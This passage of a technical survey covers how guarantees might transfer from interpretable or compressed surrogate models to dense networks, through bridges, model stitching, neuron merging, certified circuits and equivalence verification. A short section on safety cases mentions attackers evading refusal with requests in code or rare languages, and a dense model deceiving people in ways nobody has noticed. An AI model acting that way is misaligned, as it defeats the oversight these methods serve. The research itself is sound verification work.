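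The quote result is also more informative about mechanism. The edit changes the input to the last attention layer, so its effect on the output has to pass through that layer, which is where the sparse circuit moves the quote type to the end of the string. In the second experiment, the edit changes only the input to the last MLP. No later step moves information between tokens, so the edit tests how that MLP responds at the final token and gives little evidence about how the dense model recognised the line.

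A simpler way to find a steering direction, which requires no sparse model, is to subtract the dense model's activations on one of the two prompts from those on the other. With the bridge, however, the direction comes from a single channel in a circuit that people can read. The experiments are good evidence that these two channels have counterparts in the dense model, but they do not establish that the rest of each circuit does.

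### A failure that dense models share

Gao and colleagues' most striking result about dense models, the failure on long lists described earlier, came from the bracket-counting circuit and did not involve a bridge. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 computes the average number of opening brackets per token, and a head in layer 4 compares that average with a threshold. If the average is above the threshold, the model outputs two closing brackets.

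An average is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give 2/40, or 0.05, the same as one among 20. Gao and colleagues exploited this with two attacks. In the first, they put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment above a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one. In the second, which they call context dilution, they used long nested lists of up to about 70 elements. This attack worked on the full sparse model as well as on the circuit.

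Gao and colleagues give no failure rates for the dense models that made the same mistake. They take the shared failure as evidence that the weakness is not specific to weight-sparse training, which seems right. Dense models may also count brackets by averaging, but they could fail on long lists for other reasons, such as their training data containing few of them.

Even if both models used the same mechanism, a guarantee proved for the sparse model might not hold for the dense one. Suppose someone proved that the sparse model correctly closes every nested list of up to 20 elements. A dense model that also averages, but has a higher threshold, could start failing at 15 elements.

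### Bridges and model stitching

Bridges build on an older technique, model stitching. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) tested whether two image classifiers represent the same information by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a small learned conversion.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measurement. Take the later layers of network A and feed them the early activations r of another network, converted by a map s from some simple family such as linear maps. The stitching penalty is

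min over s of loss(A's later layers ∘ s ∘ r) − loss(A).

Both networks stay frozen, and only s is trained. The penalty was up to about 3 percentage points of error when the networks differed only in their random starting weights, and about 5 when one was trained with labels and the other without.

The conversion has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task itself and make any two networks look compatible. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and the combined network performed much worse, especially when they joined the two at later layers. When they instead retrained all the layers above the join, the network could perform about as well with a random lower half as with a trained one.

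A bridge also has simple conversions, but it lacks the second safeguard because Gao and colleagues train the sparse model to work with the dense one. In the dense-to-sparse passes, all the layers above the join can adapt. This is reasonable if the aim is to make a matching surrogate, but it makes a successful hybrid pass weaker evidence of a shared computation than a successful stitch between two frozen networks would be.

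Even that evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez and colleagues found that a layer could stand in for all the proportionally earlier layers of the other network, although they had expected each layer to be compatible with only a few nearby ones.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together two networks that they knew represented different things. One classified grey images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and the other had seen only plain patches of colour. They assigned each colour a digit's label and trained a conversion so that the digit network's later layers would sort the patches. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer they tried, although none of its inputs contained a digit.

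Smith and colleagues even replaced the first network with random noise, grouped into one cluster for each class. When they stitched this noise into the later layers of a standard photo classifier, accuracy was between 97% and 100%, compared with 76% for the classifier on real photos. Stitching at the two earliest points failed. They argue that the high accuracies arise because the conversion only has to map each cluster to a region that the later layers already associate with the right label, regardless of what the cluster originally represented.

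These stitches only had to produce the right label from a fixed list, which is easier than reproducing the dense model's activations and its probabilities for every possible next token, as a bridge must. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) supports matching activations directly. Stitches trained only on the task can give good results while producing activations far outside the receiving network's normal range, and they can fail to identify which layers correspond. Direct matching worked better, so Gao and colleagues' conversion loss fixes a weakness of ordinary stitching.

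It does not fix all of them. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) observes that stitching tests whether converted activations lead to the right outputs, but not which inputs lead to the same activations. Suppose one network recognises an object by its shape and another by its colour. On data where shape and colour always go together, their activations can match perfectly. If only the colour then changes, the first network's answer stays the same but the second's changes. A robustness guarantee covers this sort of change, so training text in which two cues always occur together cannot show whether the guarantee transfers.

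Some theory describes what a good stitch implies on average. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that training a stitch with the usual prediction loss minimises an information gap. This gap is the information about a given task that one representation can add once the other is known, counting only what the permitted maps can use. A small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the expected error of a stitched model using kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between inputs match across two representations. Because the bound covers only expected error, the model could still make large errors on rare inputs.

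### What a proof would need from a bridge

The layer-by-layer argument in the previous section needs a map that makes the two models' activations comparable, and a decoder is such a map. Let e(i) be the largest distance, over the domain, between the converted sparse activations gᵢ(sᵢ) and the dense activations dᵢ. From any sparse activations s there are two routes to the dense activations one sublayer later. One is to convert s and run the dense sublayer, and the other is to run the sparse sublayer and convert the result. Let δᵢ be the largest disagreement between them,

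δᵢ = max over s of ‖ Dᵢ(gᵢ(s)) − gᵢ₊₁(Sᵢ(s)) ‖,

where s ranges over all the activations that inputs in the domain can produce. The earlier recurrence then applies, with δᵢ in place of δ and the dense sublayer's Lipschitz bound as L.

A proof would also need the error at the start and at the end. The starting error should be easy to find if the first activations depend only on the token, because one can then try every token in the vocabulary (2,048 in Gao and colleagues' experiments). At the end, the proof has to compare the dense model's scores with the sparse model's own scores, because a verifier would have proved something about the sparse model's scores. None of the loss terms makes that comparison directly. The closest is the term for the hybrid pass that switches to the sparse model at the very beginning.

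Bridge training lowers all these errors on average over Python code. Gao and colleagues report no worst-case value for any of them, so there is no δᵢ to put into the recurrence. Even with a δᵢ, L would still cause the enormous growth with depth described earlier.

The argument has to use the decoder because the encoder has no Lipschitz bound. With k = 1, AbsTopK turns (1.00, 0.99) into (1.00, 0). Raising the second number by 0.02 changes the output to (0, 1.01), a jump of about 1.4. An even smaller change can cause a similar jump if the two numbers are closer together. The sparse model also applies AbsTopK inside its layers, so a verifier would have to handle these jumps to bound δᵢ.

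Small conversion errors can also be weak evidence that each sparse channel has a counterpart in the dense model. A sparse model on Hugging Face, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, follows Gao and colleagues' procedure and has two layers, 1,024 residual channels and 1 in 64 weights nonzero. Its encoders keep 256 of the channels active, while the dense model it is bridged to appears, from its name, to have only 128 channels. In principle, a linear decoder can rebuild any list of 128 numbers from 256 suitable ones, so reconstruction could be accurate even if some sparse channels had no dense counterpart.

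Steering tests individual channels, but so far it has been tried on only two of them, with a handful of prompts. A successful edit shows that at least one direction translates as intended, but a guarantee requires showing that all the others do too.

Gao and colleagues call their work on dense models preliminary, and still do in their ICML 2026 abstract. In a forum post announcing the paper, Gao writes that the main hope is to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and learn general lessons from it. Others have not taken bridges much further. Drori trained two-layer sparse models with bridges to a dense one, but didn't use the bridges in any of the results and later considered including them a mistake that only added complexity.

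### Bridging a narrow set of inputs

Understanding how a leading model handles every possible input would be far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving refusal, deception or goal-seeking. They think this could be valuable for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

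To study refusal, a developer could collect harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, then train a bridged model on the dense model's responses. In the sparse circuit, refusal might depend heavily on a channel that detects the names of weapons. The developer could edit that channel through the bridge to see whether the dense model stops refusing. They could also write harmful requests that avoid weapon names and try them directly on the dense model. They could measure how often the two models disagree on fresh prompts of the same kind. The results would be useful evidence in a safety case.

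It would not cover requests unlike the ones collected, and attackers look for those. A request in code or in a rare language might lead the dense model to compute its answer in a way the bridged model was never trained to imitate. Deception is even harder to cover, because the developer needs examples of it to train on. If the dense model deceives people in a way nobody has noticed, the training set will probably not contain it.

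Narrow data also makes it easier to find the wrong explanation. In an example from Drori's work on pruning, the task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. The two people in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by finding the gender of the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Drori pruned one sparse model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used this shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender. The full sparse model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut.

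Those circuits misrepresented even the model they came from, with no bridge to a dense model involved. A safety case built on a bridged circuit would have to show that the circuit matches the sparse model and that the sparse model matches the dense one. It would also need separate evidence that deployment inputs resemble those used for the comparison. Prompts that break patterns in the training set, like the same-gender names in Drori's test, would be a good place to start.

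## Surrogates built from the dense model's own weights

Bridge training makes two models agree on average but does not limit how much they can differ on a single input. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by computing the surrogate from the dense model's own weights. They merge neurons, delete parts or factor matrices, so every difference between the two models comes from a change they made. In some cases, they can prove a bound on the effect of that change or ensure that any error only makes the guarantee more conservative.

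Most of these methods come from verification research, where the aim is to shrink a network until a verifier can handle it. Making the result readable to people has usually been a secondary goal.

### Erring on the safe side

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, construct a small network whose output is never below the original's. They consider networks with one output and properties of the form "the output never exceeds c". Adding a few neurons at the end can turn many other properties into this form. If the small network's output stays at or below c on the whole domain, so does the original's. The two outputs may be far apart, but the proof needs no ε because the small network's output never underestimates the original's.

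The neurons are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Pushing the network's output upwards requires knowing whether raising each neuron raises or lowers that output. Many neurons do both, through different connections, so Elboher and colleagues split them. They first replace each neuron with two copies with the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones. Then, working backwards from the output, they split each copy again, so that one part feeds only neurons that raise the output and the other feeds only neurons that lower it. The enlarged network computes exactly the same function with at most four times as many neurons, and each neuron now affects the output in only one direction.

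Any two neurons of the same type in the same layer can then merge. Each outgoing weight of the merged neuron is the sum of the two original weights. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two originals if the neuron raises the output, and the smaller if the neuron lowers the output. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

Here is an example adapted from theirs. Three neurons that raise the output read two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both range from 0 to 1:

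v₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)
v₂ = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)
v₃ = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂)

The output is y = 4v₁ + 4v₂ + 4v₃, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 40. Merging all three neurons gives 12·max(0, 4x₁ − x₂), since 4 and −1 are the largest weights on x₁ and x₂. Because the inputs are never negative, the merged output is at least as large as y everywhere. But it equals 48 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which is above the limit. The original network outputs 4 + 16 + 8 = 28 at that point, so the counterexample is spurious, meaning that it exists only in the smaller network.

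The program now refines the small network by taking one neuron back out of the merger. For each original neuron, it multiplies the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value at the counterexample, and picks the neuron with the largest product. For v₁, the weight on x₁ and the neuron's value both rose from 1 to 4, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. The products for v₃ and v₂ are 4 and 0. With v₁ separate again, the network computes 4·max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) + 8·max(0, 4x₁ − x₂). This is at most 36, so the limit of 40 holds for the original too.

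No merger would have met a limit of 30, because even the best pair, v₁ and v₃, gives a maximum of 32. The program would have returned to the original network, and it always terminates because it can fall back to it.

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, that produce turning advice to help an unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Given 20 hours for each of 90 problems, the Marabou verifier solved 35 by itself and 58 with abstraction. On the problems that both versions solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The abstract networks that settled these problems were larger than the originals, averaging 385 nodes against 310, because the method splits neurons before merging them. Elboher and colleagues presume the abstract networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons stayed merged.

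On 900 robustness problems, the final networks averaged 104 nodes, and the median time dropped from 15 seconds to 0.026. But the method solved only 805 of the problems, while Marabou alone solved 893. Abstraction can save a lot of time or add work, depending on how much slack the property has.

Networks made this way are poorly suited to interpretation. Merging v₁ and v₃, for example, takes the weight on x₁ from v₃ and the weight on x₂ from v₁, so the merged neuron computes something that no neuron in the original does. The small network's output is useful only as an upper limit on y, so proving that y stays above some value would need a different small network.

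### Merging neurons that behave alike

In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) try to build a smaller network whose outputs are neither far above nor far below the original's. They run the original network on a set of inputs, X, and record each neuron's activations. Within each layer, they use k-means clustering to group neurons with similar activations. From each group they keep the neuron nearest the centre, delete the others and add their outgoing weights to its own. If neurons p and q, with outgoing weights w_p and w_q, always had the same value z, merging them would change nothing, because w_p·z + w_q·z = (w_p + w_q)·z. If their values differ, merging them introduces an error.

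Let ε⁽ˡ⁾ list how far each neuron in layer l is from the one that represents it, and let err⁽ˡ⁾ be the difference between the two networks' activations. Ashok and colleagues prove that

|err⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾| ≤ |W⁽ˡ⁾ err⁽ˡ⁾| + ε⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

This formula resembles the earlier recurrence for error growth, but it uses the layer's actual weights W⁽ˡ⁾ instead of a Lipschitz bound and the merging distance instead of δ. We usually know only the size of the error, not its sign, so applying the formula over several layers means taking absolute values of the weights, and the bound soon becomes loose.

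Their second method lifts a proof from the small network to the original. It uses DeepPoly, a sound verifier that computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron over the domain. Split the small network's weights into the positive ones, W₊, and the negative ones, W₋, and let b be the biases. Starting from the exact range of the inputs, the lifted bounds for each hidden layer are

upper⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = max(0, W₊(upper⁽ˡ⁾ + ε⁽ˡ⁾) + W₋(lower⁽ˡ⁾ − ε⁽ˡ⁾) + b)

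lower⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = max(0, W₊(lower⁽ˡ⁾ − ε⁽ˡ⁾) + W₋(upper⁽ˡ⁾ + ε⁽ˡ⁾) + b).

The output layer uses the same formulas without the max. According to the lifting theorem, the resulting ranges contain those that DeepPoly would find for the original network. If the correct label's lower bound is above every other label's upper bound, the original is robust as well.

In a small example from the paper, DeepPoly shows that the small network's score is at least 5 for the correct class and at most 4 for the competing class. Lifting these bounds to the dense network changes them to 5 − 2ε and 4 + ε, so the proof holds for the dense network only if ε is below 1/3.

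The main test used a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with six hidden layers of 300 neurons. DeepPoly verified the original as robust on 197 of 200 images, in 48 minutes. Ashok and colleagues then merged neurons in four of the layers:

| Neurons removed from layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Reduction in size | Images for which the proof carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 |
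| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 |
| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9% | 190 |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 |

At a reduction of 14.7%, the whole procedure took 36 minutes, a quarter less than verifying the original network. At larger reductions, the number of proofs that carried over to the original dropped suddenly. DeepPoly still verified the smallest network on 196 images, but none of those proofs carried over because the lifted bounds had become too wide.

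The small network can remain an excellent classifier long after the error bound has stopped being useful, so high accuracy is not evidence that the bound is still useful. In a separate experiment, Ashok and colleagues removed 39.9% of the neurons from a network of the same shape and lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. With 1,000 neurons per layer, they could remove 61.7%.

### Do sampled distances cover a neighbourhood?

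The lifting theorem has a more serious problem. Robustness is a claim about every point in a neighbourhood, but Ashok and colleagues define ε by distances measured on the inputs in X. At one step, their proof assumes that a deleted neuron's bounds over the whole neighbourhood are within ε of its representative's. The definition of ε does not guarantee this, contrary to what they say, because two neurons can agree at every input in X and differ elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

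Suppose h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1), the output is 3.2 − h₁ − h₂, and X contains only x = 1. Both neurons equal 1 at x = 1, so the measured distance is 0 and the merged network computes 3.2 − 2h₁. For x from 0.5 to 1.5, the merged output is at least 0.2. Lifting this bound with ε = 0 would imply that the original output is also positive on that interval, but at x = 1.5 it is 3.2 − 1.5 − 2 = −0.3.

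Adding x = 1.5 to X would reveal a distance of 0.5 and block the transfer. One extra point is enough here, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and no practical sample covers a neighbourhood in that many dimensions. The lifted proofs therefore depend on distances that nobody has proved.

The conclusions in the MNIST test are probably still correct. DeepPoly verified 197 of the 200 cases on the original network, so at least 192 of the 195 lifted cases must be among them. But this check requires verifying the original network, which lifting is meant to avoid.

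Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, close this gap by merging neurons using bounds that hold over the whole domain. They compute a range for every neuron in a layer and group those whose entire ranges lie within some tolerance of a common value. They then delete the group, multiply its ranges by its outgoing weights, and add the result to the next layer's biases, which become ranges. These ranges include everything the deleted neurons could have contributed, so a property verified for the reduced network also holds for the original.

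In the example above, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 2. Deleting both leaves an output between −0.3 and 2.7. The verifier would have to return "unknown", which is correct because the property is false.

The method works because many neurons barely vary near a given input. For a particular image, many sigmoid neurons stay close to 0 or 1. In image networks, neurons for neighbouring pixels also often have similar values. Ladner and Althoff choose the tolerance automatically and build the reduced network during verification. They report cutting networks to a fraction of their original size with little loss of precision, whereas the earlier approach of clustering on a dataset leaves 80 to 90% of neurons when formal bounds are required. However, their reduced network covers only one set of inputs, such as those near a single image, so a new specification generally requires a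 new network.

Neurons that produce the same output on every input can sometimes be identified from their weights. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) groups neurons that have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. For example, two neurons in a group might always output the same value a. If one neuron in the next layer gives them weights of 1 and 3, and another gives them 2 and 2, both next-layer neurons receive 4a from the group, so they can also be merged if they match in all other respects. The reduced network has exactly the same outputs as the original, so there is no error to bound.

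Many networks have few such exact matches, so Prabhakar also defines an approximate version in which biases and totals may differ by up to δ. This allows larger reductions and bounds how much the outputs can change. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression* (2022) instead computes a bound after the smaller network has been built. It combines the large and small networks into one that outputs the difference between their outputs, then computes a range for that difference.

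### Circuits with a certificate

A circuit is also a surrogate made from the dense model's weights, since it keeps some parts and fixes the rest at constant values. Researchers normally test how well it matches the model on sampled inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove it for a continuous domain. They require that

‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the domain,

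where the domain consists of small neighbourhoods around a batch of images.

To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full model, feed both the same input and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and go through its components one by one, deleting each one if the verifier can still prove the bound without it.

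Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using sampled inputs instead of proofs. The components were neurons for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft), they were convolutional filters, small pattern detectors that slide over the image.

| Dataset | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that stay within δ throughout | Size of certified circuit | Time to certify |
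|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than half a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the neighbourhood. The certified circuits were only one to three components larger on average.

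These circuits are tested with all other components set to zero. Gao and colleagues set them to averages instead, and either choice is somewhat arbitrary. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify that the circuit stays within δ of the model on the given images when the other components take any combination of values that they could have on some input in the domain. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages met this second condition, depending on the dataset and method. All of the certified circuits met it, and they were similar in size to the others.

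A certificate of the first kind supplies the proven worst-case error that the margin argument needs. The verifier has to process the full model and the circuit together, so a model too large to verify directly is also too large for this method. The certificate is instead useful for interpretation, because anyone studying the circuit knows that its outputs match the model's to within the proven error throughout the domain.

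Even a certified circuit may not be the only correct one, or the simplest. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that computes x₂. It outputs 1 when an odd number of its components are 1, and those components include x₂, two copies of x₁, and one that is 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ. A circuit with x₂ and both copies of x₁ is correct, and removing any one of the three breaks it, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller correct circuit. A third correct circuit combines one copy of x₁ with the component that detects a difference, and omits the x₂ component. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components can never make a valid circuit invalid, their step-by-step search won't return a circuit that stays correct when several components are removed together. They also give conditions under which that assumption holds. The search could still return the third circuit,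 which computes x₂ indirectly.

The similarly named Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify something else: that the circuit would have been the same if the examples used to find it had been slightly different. Their program deletes each example with some probability p, reruns the circuit search on what is left and repeats this 1,000 times. A component gets into the circuit only if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, with a statistical allowance for the limited number of runs. The decision then holds for any dataset reachable by adding, removing or replacing at most

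r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

examples, with 99.9% confidence. For their usual image settings, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Because the method treats the search as a black box, it also works on GPT-2 and standard image models, which are out of reach for Hadad and colleagues.

A circuit can be stable without being a faithful surrogate. Anani and colleagues find one circuit per class and test it on images of that class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, their certified circuits are 94% accurate and the full model is 7% accurate. They present this as good generalisation, which it may be if the aim is to find the parts of the model related to a concept. But it is a problem for transferring guarantees, because the circuits must disagree with the full model on at least 87% of those images, and a proof that such a circuit reliably recognises its class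 would be false of the full model.

### Factoring the weight matrices

None of these methods has produced a sparse version of a whole language model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* comes closest. It replaces a weight matrix W with a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few input channels and writes to a few output channels. For a fixed number of nonzero entries, the fitting procedure looks for the A and B that minimise

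average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over activations h recorded on sample text.

Finding the best pair is NP-hard, so the procedure alternates between improving A and improving B. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, just 16,384 tokens were enough to fit factors with half as many nonzero entries as W, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 0.0009. The procedure also worked on a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, with almost no change in loss.

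Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small was harder because the errors accumulated. With about 68% fewer nonzero weights, the loss was 3.90. Further training of the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained to be sparse from the start on 140 times as much text.

These figures measure how well each model predicts text on average. The further training also optimized text prediction, with no term for matching the dense model, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean closer agreement. Other tests compare the two models directly, using the KL divergence between their predictions and the squared error in the replaced layer's output, but these are also averages over held-out text. The paper acknowledges that they cannot guarantee agreement on every input. Its circuit scores compare each circuit with the factored model, so even a perfect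 score would not measure how much the factored model differs from the dense one.

The units seem fairly readable. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of the six units examined in the paper respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. The sample is small, though, and a language model proposed these labels.

### What a known construction is worth

Because the error matrix W − AB is known, we can calculate the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Multiplying that factor by the maximum length of h gives a worst-case error for the layer without sampling, a calculation that a separately trained surrogate does not allow.

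Factors with a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, fitted to the weights alone, still differed from W by 37% of its size, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. Fitting to sample text raised this to 42%, even though it improved the model's predictions. The text-fitted factors are most accurate on common activations. This helps average performance but may leave larger errors on the rare inputs that a guarantee has to cover.

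The error is easy to remove if sparsity is given up. The paper also tested two factorisations that reproduce W exactly, but their units connect to nearly every channel, and the resulting circuits needed more connections to account for the same behaviour. Neuron merging similarly produces smaller networks whose neurons are still densely connected. These networks are easier to verify, but there is no reason to expect them to be easier to read.

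The methods with sound bounds have also been applied only to small networks. ACAS Xu has 300 hidden neurons per network, and Hadad and colleagues worked with the small image classifiers used in verification competitions. Sparse Weight Decomposition has been applied to a model with 27 billion parameters, but only one matrix at a time and with average errors instead of bounds.

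## Proving that two separate networks are close

Researchers who make a surrogate by merging or deleting neurons can often compute its error from the changes they made. If the surrogate was trained separately, they have to compare the two networks directly, which is called equivalence verification. It has mainly been used so far in compression, where a developer shrinks a network that has already passed its checks and wants proof that the smaller one behaves the same way.

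As before, two networks are ε-equivalent on a domain if their outputs always differ by less than ε, and top-1 equivalent if they always rank the same answer first. Neither property implies the other. For example, scores of (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) differ by only 0.01 but rank different answers first. Scores of (3, 1) and (300, 1) rank the same answer first but differ by 297.

### What the complexity results mean

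One input on which the networks' outputs differ by at least ε disproves ε-equivalence, and anyone can check it by running both networks. A proof of ε-equivalence has to show that the domain contains no such input, and nobody knows a general way to make such proofs short. Problems with this asymmetry belong to the class coNP, and coNP-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

Teuber and colleagues showed in 2021 that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, because a program that compares two networks could also verify a single network. To check whether any allowed input brings the output of a network N into a forbidden region, one can build a second network from N and some extra neurons that encode the region, so that the two outputs differ by ε or more exactly when N's output is inside it. Proving the two networks ε-equivalent then proves that N's output never enters the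 region. Teuber, Kern and colleagues extended the result to top-1 equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024).

In the worst case, then, comparing a surrogate with a dense model is no easier than verifying a network directly. This holds even when the two networks share most of their weights, because the second network in the construction contains the first.

But these results describe the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. An exact method may have to consider every combination of ReLUs being on or off, which is 2³⁰⁰ combinations for 300 neurons. On a small domain, most neurons never switch, so far fewer combinations occur.

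### Joining the networks together

The simplest method is to feed the same input to both networks, subtract their outputs, and treat the combination as one network. Any existing verifier can then try to bound its output. Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, build such a network entirely from ReLUs, using the identity |a − b| = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a). If one network has fewer layers, they add layers that pass its values through unchanged.

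The goal is to transfer a safety proof from one controller to another, such as a retrained version of the first. The new system is safe if its states always stay within some distance of the old system's states and the old system keeps at least that distance from every unsafe state.

For a controller, however, ε-equivalence is too weak. After one step, the two systems are in slightly different states, so the controllers no longer receive the same input. Habeeb and colleagues therefore require the outputs to differ by at most L·d + ε whenever the inputs differ by d. For a system whose next state is A times the current state plus B times the control signal, the gap after k steps is then at most

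‖B‖ε · (rᵏ − 1)/(r − 1), where r = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L and r is not 1.

They tried this on a simulated rocket landing with L = 1 and ε = 2. In one version, r is 1.101, and the bound grows from 3.2 after 10 steps to about 30,000 after 100, far more than the rocket's starting height of 60 units. In another version, r is 0.901, and the bound never exceeds about 2. The actual gaps were smaller than the bounds in both versions.

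The five rocket controllers came from separate training runs and had up to 1,600 hidden neurons, but only two inputs. When a pair failed the requirement, the verifier usually found a violation within seconds. It took longer to prove that a pair met the requirement.

For networks with more inputs, joining the two often gives useless bounds because the verifier over-approximates each network separately. Suppose each network's output lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting the ranges gives −2 to 2, even if the networks are identical, because the subtraction ignores the fact that both outputs came from the same input.

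*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with a network of four hidden neurons and a copy with weights rounded to whole numbers. Analysing the two networks separately shows that the difference in their outputs lies between −21.83 and 21.12. The paper's tool follows the difference through the layers, which narrows the range to between −1.65 and 1.18.

### Following the difference through the layers

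This approach, differential verification, began with a tool called ReluDiff. For each neuron, ReluDiff computes a range for the difference between its values in the two networks, then uses those ranges to compute the next layer's. On the example above, it computes a range of −3.11 to 2.56. NeuroDiff is more precise because its bounds on the difference can vary with the input, whereas ReluDiff often has to use constants.

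VeryDiff, the tool from the 2024 paper, uses zonotopes. A zonotope expresses each value as a constant plus multiples of unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. When two values depend on the same unknown, the analysis can cancel what they share. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them.

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds biases. With weights w₁ and w₂ and biases b₁ and b₂ in the two networks, the difference after the layer is

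w₁ · (difference before the layer) + (w₁ − w₂) · (second network's value) + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the others add what this layer contributes.

Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, and neither network has biases. The first network multiplies x by 2 and the second by 1.8. Both start from the same x, so their outputs differ by exactly 0.2x.

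The next step is a ReLU. Each neuron can be on or off in this domain, so a zonotope has to approximate its output. If the two neurons are approximated separately, max(0, 2x) becomes x + 0.5 with an error of up to 0.5, and max(0, 1.8x) becomes 0.9x + 0.45 with an error of up to 0.45. Subtracting these approximations gives 0.1x + 0.05 with an error bound of 0.95, because the analysis treats the two errors as unrelated and adds them.

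VeryDiff instead uses the fact that a ReLU can shrink the difference between two numbers but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign. The new difference must therefore lie between 0 and 0.2x, which puts it within 0.1 of 0.1x. If the next layer multiplies by 3 in the first network and by 2.9 in the second, the affine rule gives

3 · (0.1x ± 0.1) + 0.1 · (0.9x + 0.45 ± 0.45) = 0.39x + 0.045 ± 0.345.

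| Difference after | Separate zonotopes | Differential zonotope | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First affine layer | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| ReLU | −1.0 to 1.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Second affine layer | −3.0 to 3.39 | −0.69 to 0.78 | 0 to 0.78 |

Each neuron can be always on, always off or able to switch, so a pair of neurons has nine possible combinations, and VeryDiff needs an approximation in only three of them. If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and repeats the analysis on each half. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates that the method gives a difference of exactly zero for two identical networks.

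### Results on pruned networks

Teuber, Kern and colleagues tested VeryDiff on networks for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), handwritten digits and particle physics. In each pair, the second network was a pruned copy of the first, and the particle-physics copies were also trained further. This table compares VeryDiff with whichever other tool proved the most cases.

| Networks and property | Cases | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by the other tool | Median speedup |
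|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, every output within 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 121 (α,β-CROWN) | 15 |
| Digits, every output within 1 | 701 | 352 | 175 (α,β-CROWN) | 517 |
| ACAS Xu, one chosen output | 338 | 169 | 121 (NeuroDiff) | 43 |
| Digits, one chosen output | 1,089 | 457 | 410 (NeuroDiff) | 4.5 |
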